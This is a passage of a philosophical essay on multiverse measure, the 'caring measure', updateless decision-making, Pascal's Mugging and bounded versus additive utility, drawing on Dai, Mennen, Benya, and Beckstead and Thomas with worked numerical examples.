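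The two theories also disagree about copies. Under UDASSA, an extra copy usually adds weight to an experience. For Müller, the number of copies in the outside world has no effect on what you should expect. But his postulates give only the chances of moving from one state to another, so someone deciding how much to help each person in a multiverse would still need weights for those people.

### Can you become more real by forgetting?

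If you exist wherever something matches your present state, you might exist in more places by remembering less. Suppose two quantum branches differ by a single photon. In one, it hits your eye and you see a flash, and in the other you see nothing, so your states differ. If you then forget the flash completely, and it leaves no other trace, your states become the same again. This shared state has the weight of both branches, so forgetting seems to have doubled your share of reality.

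One participant in a discussion of the argument imagines a more extreme case, in which people in a dying universe gradually strip away their memories and personalities until they become "Glyph Beings", so simple that civilisations in many other universes would think of creating them too. The people hope to survive in those universes when their own ends.

An agent who adds up weighted value gains nothing by forgetting. If each branch has weight w, there are two moments of weight w before you forget and one of weight 2w afterwards, so the total value is the same if the moments are equally good. The Glyph Beings gain nothing either. Other universes would contribute just as much weight to that simple pattern if nobody in the dying universe had turned into it, and the people who did have lost everything else they valued about themselves.

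Another participant gives a blunter example. A prison holds a hundred identical copies of one man, and a guard tells one of them that he will be shot tomorrow. The prisoner asks the guard to erase his memory of the warning, reasoning that he could then be any of the hundred and would have a 99% chance of surviving. The guard erases the memory and shoots him the next day, so one prisoner in a hundred dies, just as would have happened without the erasure.

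Under Müller's postulates, however, forgetting the warning seems to help the prisoner. If he loses every trace of it, he is in the same state as the other 99, so all of them have the same chances for what happens next. That state includes knowing that one man in a hundred will be shot, so induction from it would presumably put his chance of facing the gun at about 1%, down from near certainty. The bit model can't represent this case, because each of its states contains all the earlier ones and so nobody in it forgets anything. Müller considers that unrealistic and is working on a version that allows forgetting. He expects people in that version would seem to live in one world until they lost most of their memories, and would later find themselves in another.

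## Is measure a fact about worlds or a statement of how much one cares?

Even if everyone agreed on a weight for every world, they could still disagree about what the numbers mean. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, lists four possibilities, each of which he had considered or held at some point:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
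- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights say how real each one is. This is the reality fluid view.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights say how much you care about each.

Dai finds all four somewhat arbitrary. If only one world is real, we know nothing about the process that selected it, so we have no basis for any particular weights. A defender can reply with one commenter's example of a blackjack player, who can calculate the chance of going bust even though the next card is already on top of the pack. But the player knows which cards the pack contains, and nobody has comparable knowledge about worlds.

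If all worlds are real and you don't know which one you are in, you have no reason to favour any of them before you observe something. But infinitely many worlds can't have equal weights. Some commenters reply that calculus can spread weight evenly over a continuum, but what counts as even depends on how the worlds are labelled. Suppose each world has a label x between 0 and 1. An even spread gives half the weight to the worlds with labels below 1/2. If we relabel each world x², those same worlds have labels below 1/4, and an even spread gives them only a quarter of the weight.

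Dai thinks the difficulty is general. Weights you hold before observing anything should express total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains information. For instance, the universal distribution depends on which universal computer is chosen. Evolution may have given us sensible starting beliefs, but only through something like learning from experience, which would have needed starting weights of its own.

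Reality fluid has this problem too, and Dai isn't sure what it means for one world to be more real than another. In a comment under the post, he defends the idea by arguing that if some quantum branches exist more than others, so could some other mathematical structures. He suggests imagining the multiverse as an infinite collection of universal computers, each with a random input tape. Worlds would then have the weights of the universal distribution. This makes the idea clear, but it adds computers to a multiverse that, according to Tegmark, doesn't need any.

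Dai leans towards the caring view because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He treats it as a fallback in case there is no fact about how real each world is, or none that we could discover. An agent could still behave sensibly if the weights were part of its values, and Dai suggests that the designers of an AI could write them into its utility function. The drawback is that the weights then become one more unsolved problem about values, and it may never be solved.

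The philosopher of physics Hilary Greaves had already defended a similar idea for quantum branches in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2004). Under her "caring measure", a branch's weight represents how much a rational agent should care about what happens there, rather than how uncertain the agent is.

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that rationality doesn't require anyone to care in proportion to the Born rule. If every branch is real, people can have preferences about the whole set of branches, and these preferences needn't behave like probabilities. David Papineau had argued that nobody can justify following ordinary probabilities either, so the many-worlds view is no worse off. Price replies that ordinary probabilities are guides to acting under uncertainty, so following them needs no further justification, just as people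 who draw maps to show where they can find water needn't explain why they use the maps to find it. But someone who knows that every branch will happen isn't uncertain in the usual way, so she does need a reason to follow the weights.

### Choosing a policy for both worlds

The caring view fits well with updateless choice, which Dai developed for problems where ordinary updating seems to go wrong. Benya (2014) describes the basic idea in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. An agent starts with a prior over what reality is like and preferences about it, then considers plans that cover every circumstance it might face and chooses the one with the highest expected utility under that prior.

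Suppose you have counterparts in two worlds. In the red world, which has weight 0.6, you see a red light and have medicine that can save one person. In the green world, which has weight 0.4, you see a green light, and a donor who knows exactly how you think will save ten people if you would throw the medicine away on seeing red.

| Your policy on seeing red | Saved in the red world | Saved in the green world | Weighted total |
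| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the medicine | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Now you see a red light. If you update, you rule out the green world because nobody there sees red. Keeping the medicine saves one person and throwing it away saves nobody, so you keep it. If you are updateless, you compare the policies' totals over both worlds, using the original weights, and you throw the medicine away.

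This looks strange if the weights are beliefs about where you are, since you know you aren't in the green world. It makes more sense if they measure how much you care, because seeing a red light gives you no reason to stop caring about ten people somewhere else.

Without the donor, nothing you did on seeing red would affect the green world. The green world would contribute the same amount under both policies, so you could ignore it and get the same answer as someone who updates. Dai therefore regards ordinary updating as an approximation to updateless choice that works in most situations. A commenter under his post is puzzled by an altruist who still cares about worlds she knows she isn't in. The commenter guesses that a probability also reflects how much she thinks she can influence each world.

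### The same choices from different weights

In the earlier example, two worlds have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and act A saves ten people in the first while act B saves ten in the second. Alice thinks the first world is nine times as real, and she cares equally about everyone. Bob thinks the worlds are equally real but cares nine times as much about people in the first. Both give A a score of 9 and B a score of 1. Carol could think the second world is nine times as real and still make the same choices, if she cares 81 times as much about people in the first.

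In general, for any positive numbers cᵢ,

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ = Σᵢ (wᵢcᵢ) × (vᵢ/cᵢ)

so we can move any factor from the weights to the values without changing a single decision. No amount of watching Alice and Bob choose would tell us which of them believes in reality fluid.

This is consistent with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. As Price explains, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they determine a unique set of probabilities. But in Savage's formula, utility depends only on the consequence, so saving ten people has the same utility in either world, which Bob denies. If we apply the theorem to him anyway, it gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, just as it does for Alice, so it doesn't determine whether those numbers describe reality or how much Alice and Bob care.

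Bets don't separate belief from value either. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi considers Sleeping Beauty, whom researchers wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each waking. Every time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p, decided by a new random number each time. We might call the p at which she is indifferent her probability of heads.

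If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the options are equal when

½p + ½(2p) = ½

which gives p = 1/3. But suppose she thinks that having an identical experience a second time adds nothing. Then only the chance of getting at least one chocolate matters, and the options are equal when

½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her "probability" of heads has changed only because she values repeated experiences differently.

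Some choices can reveal whether a person thinks only one world is real. Scott Garrabrant, whose post Benya was answering, believes in a Level IV multiverse without any objective measure. In a comment under Benya's post, he says he might care more about complex worlds than he would if only one world existed, chosen at random. He attributes this to risk aversion and says he would care in much the same way if there were reality fluid.

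Risk aversion is also why the agent with square-root utility preferred the quantum coin to the digit of pi. If B now saves a hundred people, the same agent's choice between A and B depends on whether one world exists or both. If only one exists, the agent prefers A, which has an expected utility of 0.9 × √10, or about 2.8, compared with 0.1 × √100, or 1, for B. If both exist, the agent prefers B, because the weighted totals are 9 for A and 10 for B. The second calculation is the same whether the shares represent reality fluid or care.

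### Disagreement or different tastes?

The views differ about whether anyone can get the weights wrong. Suppose Ann gives two worlds weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.2 and 0.8. They agree that Ann's counterpart will receive $10 from Ben's in the first world and pay him $10 in the second. Each expects to gain 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10, or $6. If worlds have definite amounts of reality and Ann's weights are right, Ben has made a mistake and loses $6 on average. If the weights only express what they care about, neither is mistaken and the trade is good for both.

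Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter under Benya's post, thinks this is a serious problem for the caring view. He imagines a society that disagrees about which simplicity prior to use, and therefore about what a huge particle collider will find. If the weights are values, this is an ethical disagreement, and the experiment can't settle it. Those whose prior favored the wrong result can say they never made a prediction, and must live in a more complicated world than the ones they care about most.

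He also objects that one could use the caring view to defend almost any theory. Suppose you believe that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough multiverse, some of your copies live in solar systems with such a teapot. If you care mostly about those copies, you can act as if the teapot were there, and nobody can show that you are wrong.

Garrabrant accepts that no objective principle separates his weights from the teapot believer's. He compares this with morality: killing really is bad from his point of view, and it wouldn't stop being bad if he changed his mind. This is consistent, but it means accepting Kokotajlo's main point. If someone can make any theory fit ordinary behaviour by choosing suitable values, fitting ordinary behaviour is no evidence for a multiverse without a measure.

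Kokotajlo suspects that people who say they value simplicity only wish they did. If someone proved that an objective measure favoured simple worlds, he expects they would happily go back to valuing all worlds equally. Garrabrant replies that he would adopt the objective measure in place of his own instead of multiplying the two. He says he already tries to measure all worlds equally, but because there are infinitely many, "equally" has no meaning until he chooses a measure, and the complexity weights are the closest he can get.

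A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asks why, if we can choose our weights, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything happens to go well for us. Dai answers that we don't do this because we care about other worlds too, just as we don't change our utility functions to make everything infinitely good. He asks whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all worlds are real. Dai suggests that if he wouldn't, he may already care more about simple worlds. The commenter calls this a good point.

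People can still make mistakes under the caring view. Dai thinks that wishful thinking is a failure to work out what your own weights imply, and that moral arguments can help you find out what you value. But such arguments need not bring Ann and Ben to the same weights.

### What should you expect to see?

The commenter wasn't fully persuaded, because he also wanted to know what he would experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and had then experienced failure. Another commenter worried that if the weights only express how much one cares, the fact that coins land heads about half the time no longer means anything.

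The caring view can explain why we should act on such regularities. Suppose you care equally about two groups of worlds. In the first, a certain coin always lands heads. In the second, the coin is fair, and you spread your care evenly over all the sequences it could produce. You then see ten heads in a row. Your policy for this situation affects all the worlds in the first group, but only 1/1,024 of the second group by weight. You should therefore bet as if the odds were 1,024 to 1 that the coin always lands heads, which are the same odds you would get by updating.

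Price also points out that decision theory doesn't require you to experience the results of your choices. You can make a bet because you want a child to be happy after you die, and a creature that never lived to see any outcome could still choose rationally. Matolcsi goes further and explains expectation as a kind of bet. In his view, anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means having spent that time on the wrong possibility.

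A commenter under Matolcsi's post objects that winning bets and likelihood are different concepts, even if they lead to the same choices. This seems right. The commenter who tried wishing wants to know why he kept seeing failure, and saying that plans for failure mattered more doesn't explain this. Reality fluid doesn't explain this either without a further assumption, which UDASSA makes explicitly, that you are more likely to find yourself where there is more reality fluid.

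### Why does our world look simple?

If reality fluid follows the complexity weights and we should expect to be where most of it is, we should expect a fairly simple world. The caring view gives no reason to expect one. Benya asks why purple pumpkins don't fall from the sky, since they do in some mathematically possible continuation of your life. The answer under the caring view is that every possible experience happens, including the orderly ones, and you are having one of those.

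One reader replies that most complex worlds don't look simple, so we should still be very surprised to find ourselves in one that does. Benya's post anticipates part of this objection. Saying that most observers see disorder requires a measure over observers, and on this view there is none. Without one, the theory doesn't contradict what we see. But a theory that leads us to expect order still has an advantage over one that is merely compatible with it.

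The view also has an implication that Benya finds unsettling. Suppose physicists discover a short program that agrees with all their experiments. Now imagine an Earth where someone intervened in the past so that orchids never evolved. Its people would do the same experiments and find the same program, but the program would generate a world with orchids instead of theirs. We could be in the same position, with our orchids as the result of an intervention. Because so many interventions are possible, Benya thinks our world probably doesn't come from a really simple program. Someone who cares mostly about simple worlds should still act as if it does, because that is the best policy for the counterparts she cares about most.

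Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggests that evolution explains why we expect simplicity. Creatures that expected things to happen because they had never happened before would have died out. He admits he prefers this explanation to one involving magic because his own mind favours simple explanations.

Dai suggests instead that because a brain contains finite information, nobody can spread their care over the multiverse in a way that differs too much from a universal distribution. That might make the universal distribution look reasonable to us even if it isn't what we value. But the limit is loose. If it took a billion bits to describe how you distribute your care, a world could have 2^1,000,000,000 times as much weight for you as under the universal distribution. Dai also warns against treating that distribution as a standard for what we should care about.

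### A voice from the sky

Benya also doubts that anybody cares about simplicity as much as the complexity weights require. Imagine that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a Level IV multiverse without a measure. If every possible experience happens, this experience does too, but only in worlds that take extra bits to describe. If the voice adds 1,000 bits, such a world has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the same world without the voice.

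Benya considers a plan in which you act as if some things exist more than others, and spend time trying to understand what that could mean, until you hear the voice or see something else as obviously disorderly. After that, you act as if there is no measure. By the complexity weights, this plan is silly, because you give up some value in the simple worlds to investigate what is probably a mistake, and you act on the more likely theory only in worlds that hardly count. Yet Benya thinks the plan is rather good, because a world with a single strange event still seems "pretty simple" and deserves far more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of our concern.

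The other reason for the plan is that the stakes may be unequal. Benya thinks a multiverse without a measure is the more likely theory, but isn't certain. Suppose you are 90% confident in it, and that you would lose 1 unit of value by wrongly acting as if a measure existed, but 100 units by wrongly ignoring one. Your expected loss is then 0.9 units if you act as if there is a measure and 10 if you ignore it. These numbers are only an illustration, and the argument needs some way to compare value under the two theories. But it shows how someone who believes in the caring view could still have a reason to look for facts about measure.

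A reader asks whether Benya would draw the same conclusion if the voice said that we do *not* live in a Level IV multiverse. Benya says yes, because the evidence is the disorderly event, whatever the voice's words. The reader adds that he would bet on a hallucination or a prank.

### Can anyone rule out Level IV?

Perhaps we can ignore the question if it depends on a multiverse that may not exist. Dai has more recently debated this with a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, who sees no direct reason to believe in the Level IV multiverse. The student thinks that imagining many computable worlds is useful for making predictions, and that people mistake this feature of their reasoning for a feature of reality. He also expects agents who care about the entire multiverse to lose out to agents who care only about our universe.

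Dai replies that we can't confidently rule out that Level IV exists or that we ought to care about it, so we should give both possibilities some credence and work out what they imply for our decisions. He also thinks Level IV as a whole is simpler than most of the worlds in it. A short program can run every possible program, while a program for one particular universe has to specify which one.

The student objects that running every program no longer gives a shorter description when we predict our own observations, because we then have to say where we are. If the program that runs everything takes 100 bits and locating our universe takes another 900, the total is the same as for a 1,000-bit program that runs our universe alone. He also finds the argument circular, because running every program is bound to look simple if we measure simplicity by program length. Dai answers that an infinite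 collection can be simpler than its members under any definition that doesn't explicitly penalise size, and the student accepts that this is true of some collections.

They also disagree about what a superintelligence, an AI that reasons far better than people, would conclude. The student suspects it could rule out Level IV, mostly by pure thought. Dai asks how it could completely rule out that our universe is a program that runs every other program, or a bank of computers that does the same. He thinks such hypotheses together will always have non-negligible weight, because they are consistent and not very complicated.

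The student thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that we live in something like a multiverse weighted by simplicity. He is also fairly confident that a superintelligence would consider it a mistake to take the idea seriously. These positions are compatible because a person can give an idea some credence and still expect a better reasoner to reject it. By the end, he says his intuitions have moved slightly towards Dai's.

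Dai makes the stronger case in this exchange, because the student offers only a suspicion about future arguments. But a hypothesis can have non-negligible weight without changing what anyone should do. Dai's reply gives an agent a reason to work out what Level IV would imply, but leaves open how to compare value across an entire multiverse with value in a single world.

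## Should value be additive over parts at all?

Every weighting considered so far sums value over parts, whether its weights describe reality or express care. In 2017, Alex Mennen argued that this summing is a mistake. It relies on what he calls the "linear utility hypothesis", the assumption that the value an experience adds does not depend on the rest of reality. This is separability applied to everything that exists. Under this assumption, if one inhabited planet is worth 1 unit, n copies of it are worth n units.

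Mennen has some sympathy for a weaker claim, that value is approximately linear for small changes. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so if reality is vast and you can affect only a tiny part of it, saving 20,000 birds should be worth about ten times as much as saving 2,000. But this argument doesn't support linearity for a change as large as saving 3↑↑↑3 lives.

### Mennen's counterexamples

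Mennen asks us to choose between a safe future in which 10¹⁰⁰ people live long and happy lives, and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance that humanity goes extinct now. Under the linear hypothesis, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10¹⁰², or 10¹⁰¹, which is ten times as much as the safe future. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the safe future anyway, and they can't justify that choice by objecting to tiny probabilities, because 10% isn't tiny.

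One commenter replies that extinction might have a value far below zero. The safe future is better if extinction counts as a loss of more than 10¹⁰¹. Mennen answers that any fixed penalty stops mattering once both populations are large enough. Another commenter, who would tentatively take the gamble, suspects that people just compare the exponents, 100 and 102.

The example also doesn't show why people refuse. They may think each extra life adds less and less value, or they may think 10¹⁰² people are a hundred times as good as 10¹⁰⁰ but dislike risking everything. Both attitudes conflict with linear utility, but someone with the second can still add up value over things that exist together.

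In Mennen's other example, which involves no risk, you can either live n more ordinary years, or live one more year and then relive it n times, losing your memory of it each time. Even if the coming year will be better than average, so that adding up the years favours the repeats, Mennen expects nearly everyone to choose the ordinary life. People care how their experiences relate to each other. A defender of additivity can treat a whole life as a single part, so that lives add up but years don't. That works only if the value of one life has a limit.

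Mennen thinks Pascal's Mugging is the best test of whether human utility is bounded. Suppose you prefer A to B. If your utility is unbounded, then for any probability p above zero, there is some outcome C so good that you would accept B instead of A for a chance p of getting C. An agent like that would pay the mugger rather than look for clever reasons to refuse. Since nearly everyone refuses, however many lives the mugger promises, Mennen concludes that human utility is bounded.

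One critic objects that our instincts about numbers are bad and that we often overrule them. For example, a threat to 1,000 lives can feel as urgent as a threat to 10,000, but on reflection we don't think it is. Mennen replies that we have a specific reason to overrule this feeling. Both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population, so valuing them at any ratio other than ten to one would put an odd bend in the curve relating value to the number of lives. He has seen no similar reason for astronomical numbers. That seems fair, although the lack of a reason to value astronomical numbers linearly isn't evidence that value has an upper limit.

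### Does anyone believe the leverage penalty?

People who add up value linearly can still refuse the mugger by appealing to the leverage penalty, but Mennen doubts that they really give the mugger's story a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Suppose the sky has opened, and the mugger says that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then some unlikely claim X is also true. Mennen thinks that if someone later offered you a bet on X at very good odds, you might well take it. But if you still gave the mugger's story the tiny probability that the penalty requires, his remark would give you no reason to think X more likely than before.

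He also gives a numerical example of the mugger's reply that anyone who could be persuaded must already find his story fairly probable. If the hole in the sky has a probability of 10⁻¹², and seeing it would raise your confidence in the story to one in a thousand, the story already has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky admits to feeling nervous about handing over five dollars for a chance of about 10⁹ in 3↑↑↑3 of doing any good. An agent whose utility is linear in lives saved wouldn't be nervous, since the expected gain is a billion lives. Mennen takes the nervousness as a sign that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded.

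Mennen's other objection is meant for ideal reasoners. In this scenario, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and a being with the mugger's powers approaches exactly one of them. If that copy refuses to pay, the being kills all the others. An updateless agent chooses one policy for all the copies, so the penalty does not apply. The scenario is very unlikely, but its probability is greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑3, so it seems you should pay.

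Critics pointed out an alternative to this story, in which there are just as many copies but the only muggers are ordinary liars. If one copy in ten billion meets a liar, a policy of paying means that 3↑↑↑3 × 10⁻¹⁰ copies lose five dollars each. This alternative is also much more probable, so refusing is the better policy.

Mennen accepts this in a follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, but adds a larger world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies of you, where 3↑↑↑3 of them meet honest muggers who each control the fates of 3↑↑↑3 others. With that world included, you should pay. Adding a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies and only liars reverses the verdict, adding one with (3↑↑↑3)³ copies can reverse it again, and so on. Mennen compares asking for the final answer to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … comes to 0 or 1. Because the sum of value over these worlds doesn't converge,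 he withdraws his claim that linear value implies you should pay.

This is his strongest argument, because it doesn't rely on anyone's instincts about muggers. But it is an argument against adding up unweighted value.

### Dai's reply

Mennen grants that if the measure is finite, expected utility converges as long as local value is bounded. A finite measure also makes the mugger's task harder. Suppose you believe your own measure is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the total is 1, he can control 3↑↑↑3 times your measure only if your measure is at most 1 in 3↑↑↑3, so he has to persuade you that it is that small. If you give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, you can refuse to pay.

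He still rejects linear value. He sees no strong reason to believe in an objective measure, and if there isn't one, he doesn't see why he should care more about an experience in one piece of the universe than about the same experience in another.

Dai replies that Tegmark's multiverse has infinitely many pieces, each with infinitely many copies embedded in other pieces. Nobody can care about all of them equally, so it seems we need something like a measure to have preferences at all. Dai asks what utility is if it isn't a weighted total of local value. Mennen answers that human value is complicated. He can't offer any general rule nearly as restrictive as the linear hypothesis, and he expects any such rule to be wrong.

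Mennen may be right about human value, but this doesn't solve Dai's problem. Somebody who values variety, or the relations between experiences, still has to compare infinite collections of experiences. But Dai's argument supports having a measure more than it supports adding up the value of the parts. An agent could use a measure to say how much of each kind of experience exists and then combine those amounts non-additively.

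Another participant in the discussion thinks a measure can be natural without being physically real. With a complicated enough code, you could read a mind into the activity of a city's traffic lights. We don't worry about such minds, because the code itself supplies all of their structure. But locating an ordinary mind in an enormous universe might take just as many bits, and then it is hard to see why a physically real measure would include only one of them. Mennen calls this a good point, but notes that the universe could be infinite and uniform. No place would then be easier to specify than any other, and there might be no natural finite measure.

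### A ceiling on value

The simplest alternative to a measure is to put a ceiling on value directly. Let N be the number of good lives and s a scale that we choose, and define

V = 1 − exp(−N/s)

where exp(x) means e to the power of x, and e is about 2.718. V is 0 if there are no lives, about 0.63 if there are s of them, and 0.99995 if there are 10s. As long as N is much smaller than s, V is close to N/s, so saving twice as many people is about twice as good.

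If utility is bounded, expected utility always converges. A commenter under Mennen's original post gives another reason for a bound. Savage's theorem always produces a bounded utility function, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's allows unbounded ones but covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Neither theorem therefore supports using an unbounded function to evaluate gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

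Even with a ceiling on value, whether to pay the mugger depends on s. The first life is worth about 1/s and no number of lives can be worth more than 1, so the mugger can't offer more than about s times the value of one life. If his story has a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹ and five dollars is worth a millionth of a life, you should pay if s is more than 10²⁹⁵. You need s to be below about 10¹⁰¹ to prefer the safe future in Mennen's example, and far above 10¹⁰ to value everyone on Earth about equally. That leaves a range of about ninety orders of magnitude, and the formula gives no reason to choose one value in it over another.

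Weighted addition has a ceiling too, as long as local value does. But with fixed weights, part i contributes wᵢvᵢ whatever the other parts are like. Under the exponential formula, one more life adds about

(1/s) × exp(−N/s)

which depends on how many other good lives there are. Suppose s is 10¹². Saving one person in an otherwise empty universe is worth 10⁻¹². If 3 × 10¹³ good lives already exist, saving ten billion people is worth about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, less than a thousandth as much.

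The two ceilings also mean different things. A weighted total can approach its ceiling only if nearly all the weight is on excellent lives, which leaves little to improve. V, however, can be almost 1 while billions of people live in misery, if enough happy people exist elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could hardly be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

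If value is not additive, what you should do can depend on what exists far away. Suppose you can save a million people by breaking a promise, and keeping the promise is worth 10⁻⁹ whatever else exists. In an otherwise empty universe, the rescue is worth 10⁻⁶, so you should break the promise. If distant galaxies contain 10¹³ happy people, the rescue is worth only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so you should keep the promise and let the million die.

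Under the exponential formula, a known number of distant people lowers the value of every rescue by the same proportion, so it can't change which of two rescues is better. Most other formulas don't have this property. Take V = N/(N + s), which also approaches 1. In an empty universe, creating s lives for certain is worth 0.5 and an even chance of creating 4s is worth 0.4, so the certain option is better. If 9s people already live in other galaxies, the gamble is better, because it brings the total value to an average of 0.914, compared with about 0.909 for the certain option.

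Even the exponential formula goes wrong if you aren't sure how many distant people there are. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case of this kind for every theory that puts such a limit on what extra lives can justify. Here is a version with s at 10¹². There is a 50% chance that another galaxy contains 3 × 10¹³ happy people, and nothing you do can affect it. You have two plans:

- **The long shot** creates 3 × 10¹³ people here with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³, and it succeeds only if the other galaxy is empty.
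- **The even chance** creates a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability, and it succeeds exactly when the other galaxy is full.

The long shot is worth about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The even chance is worth at most 0.5 × exp(−30), or about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, because it adds people only where V is already close to 1. So the long shot is about ten times as good, even though the even chance looks overwhelmingly better if we ignore the other galaxy.

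### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every alternative to the ceiling also has serious problems, and they don't conclude that we should drop it. They begin with a story in which you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by just 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and you die that night.

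Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. There are three possible responses. On a *timid* theory, one of the swaps is not an improvement, however many years the devil adds. On a *reckless* theory, every swap is an improvement and the last ticket is better than the first. On a *non-transitive* theory, every swap is an improvement, but a series of improvements doesn't have to end in something better.

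An agent with a ceiling is timid. With the exponential formula applied to years of life and s at 1,000 years, the tickets are worth:

| Swaps made | Years | Probability | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.99596 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.99501 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | under 10⁻²¹ | under 10⁻²¹ |

The agent makes four swaps and refuses the fifth, giving up 90,000 years to avoid an extra 0.1% risk. A larger s would only move the refusal to a later swap.

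Timidity has other drawbacks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. It can be modified so that, if it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. A second modification changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. If the machine works, each modification almost certainly multiplies the number of people saved by ten, and at worst reduces it by one. After a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent who won't exchange the original machine for this one has to reject at least one of the modifications.

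Timid agents can also end up betting on long shots, which is what they were trying to avoid. In one example, a utopia's historians record a long and happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. The government can give a modest benefit either to everybody alive, which will work if the records are accurate, or to a few people, which will work only if the conspiracy is real. If the past was happy, value is already near its ceiling, so helping everybody adds almost nothing. A timid government may therefore choose to help the few, even though the conspiracy almost certainly isn't real.

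Some people prefer to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas develop the most defensible version of this approach they can, which uses the extreme ends of a range of outcomes only to break ties. An agent who follows it must still say that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance of creating one life, if the first probability is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold for ignoring probabilities and the second is a trillionth of a percent above it.

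Recklessness, also called fanaticism, avoids these problems but creates others. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states it for disasters, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a more extreme disaster is worse. Reckless agents violate dominance principles much like the one in Christiano's impossibility results. They would also give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a vast finite one. Since an infinite good is better still, they would give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything searching for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and would keep searching as their doubts grew.

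Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to other writers. Its obvious drawback is that someone who has made all 50,000 swaps might then pay to get the first ticket back and start again.

Nor can you avoid recklessness just by thinking that timidity is probably right. Suppose you maximise expected utility even when you are unsure which theory of value is true, and you prefer A to B whenever every theory you take seriously ranks A at least as high and one of them ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

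u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

with every α above zero. If any one of the theories has an unbounded utility function, yours is unbounded too. This is how a 1% doubt about the division rule came to control every decision. You could instead follow only the theory you find most likely, but then you would have to give up one of the two assumptions.

Weighted addition doesn't avoid the paradox either. The moments of a very long life share a limited total weight, so an agent who uses weights will also refuse one of the devil's swaps. With fixed weights, though, the value of helping people here doesn't depend on who lives in other galaxies. But equally good lives count unequally because of where they are. Under the division rule, which treats all the nodes in a world alike, the weights depend on the size of the world, so the value of helping people here again depends partly on distant places.

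### Would most of the promised lives be repeats?

Duplicates give a separate reason to doubt additivity. A human life can go in only finitely many ways, because a brain has finitely many distinguishable states. Suppose, generously, that a brain contains 10²⁷ atoms and that each can be in 10¹⁰⁰ states. That allows 10^(10²⁹) brain states. If we divide a century into trillionths of a second, we get about 3 × 10²¹ moments, so there are at most about 10^(3 × 10⁵⁰) different lives.

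That is much less than a googolplex and incomparably less than 3↑↑↑3. If the mugger saves 3↑↑↑3 human beings, nearly all of them must have exactly the same experiences as someone else he saves. He could promise larger minds instead, but for 3↑↑↑3 minds to all be different, the number of bits in a typical one would itself have to be an exponential tower of more than seven trillion 3s.

If exact repeats add nothing, the total value of human lives is bounded and the sum converges. But you would still have to pay the mugger, because the bound is so high that multiplying 10^(3 × 10⁵⁰) lives by a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹ still leaves an enormous number.

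Bostrom argued in a 2006 paper that two brains in the same state produce two experiences, so repeats do count. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. If identical brain states produced only one experience between them, nobody could add an experience to the universe or prevent one. Torturing somebody would make no difference, because that pain would exist anyway. Bostrom rejects this conclusion because he thinks torture obviously does make a difference.

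This is the doctor's problem from the beginning, and solving it takes a measure, not just a count of copies. With a measure, we can take a middle position in which each repeat adds something, but less than the one before. If value grew with the square root of the weight of each kind of experience, for example, a doctor would still have a reason to move weight from suffering to recovery. Bostrom's argument rules out only the view that repeats add nothing. A stubborn opponent could also say that the argument shows what we would like to be true about experience, rather than what is true.

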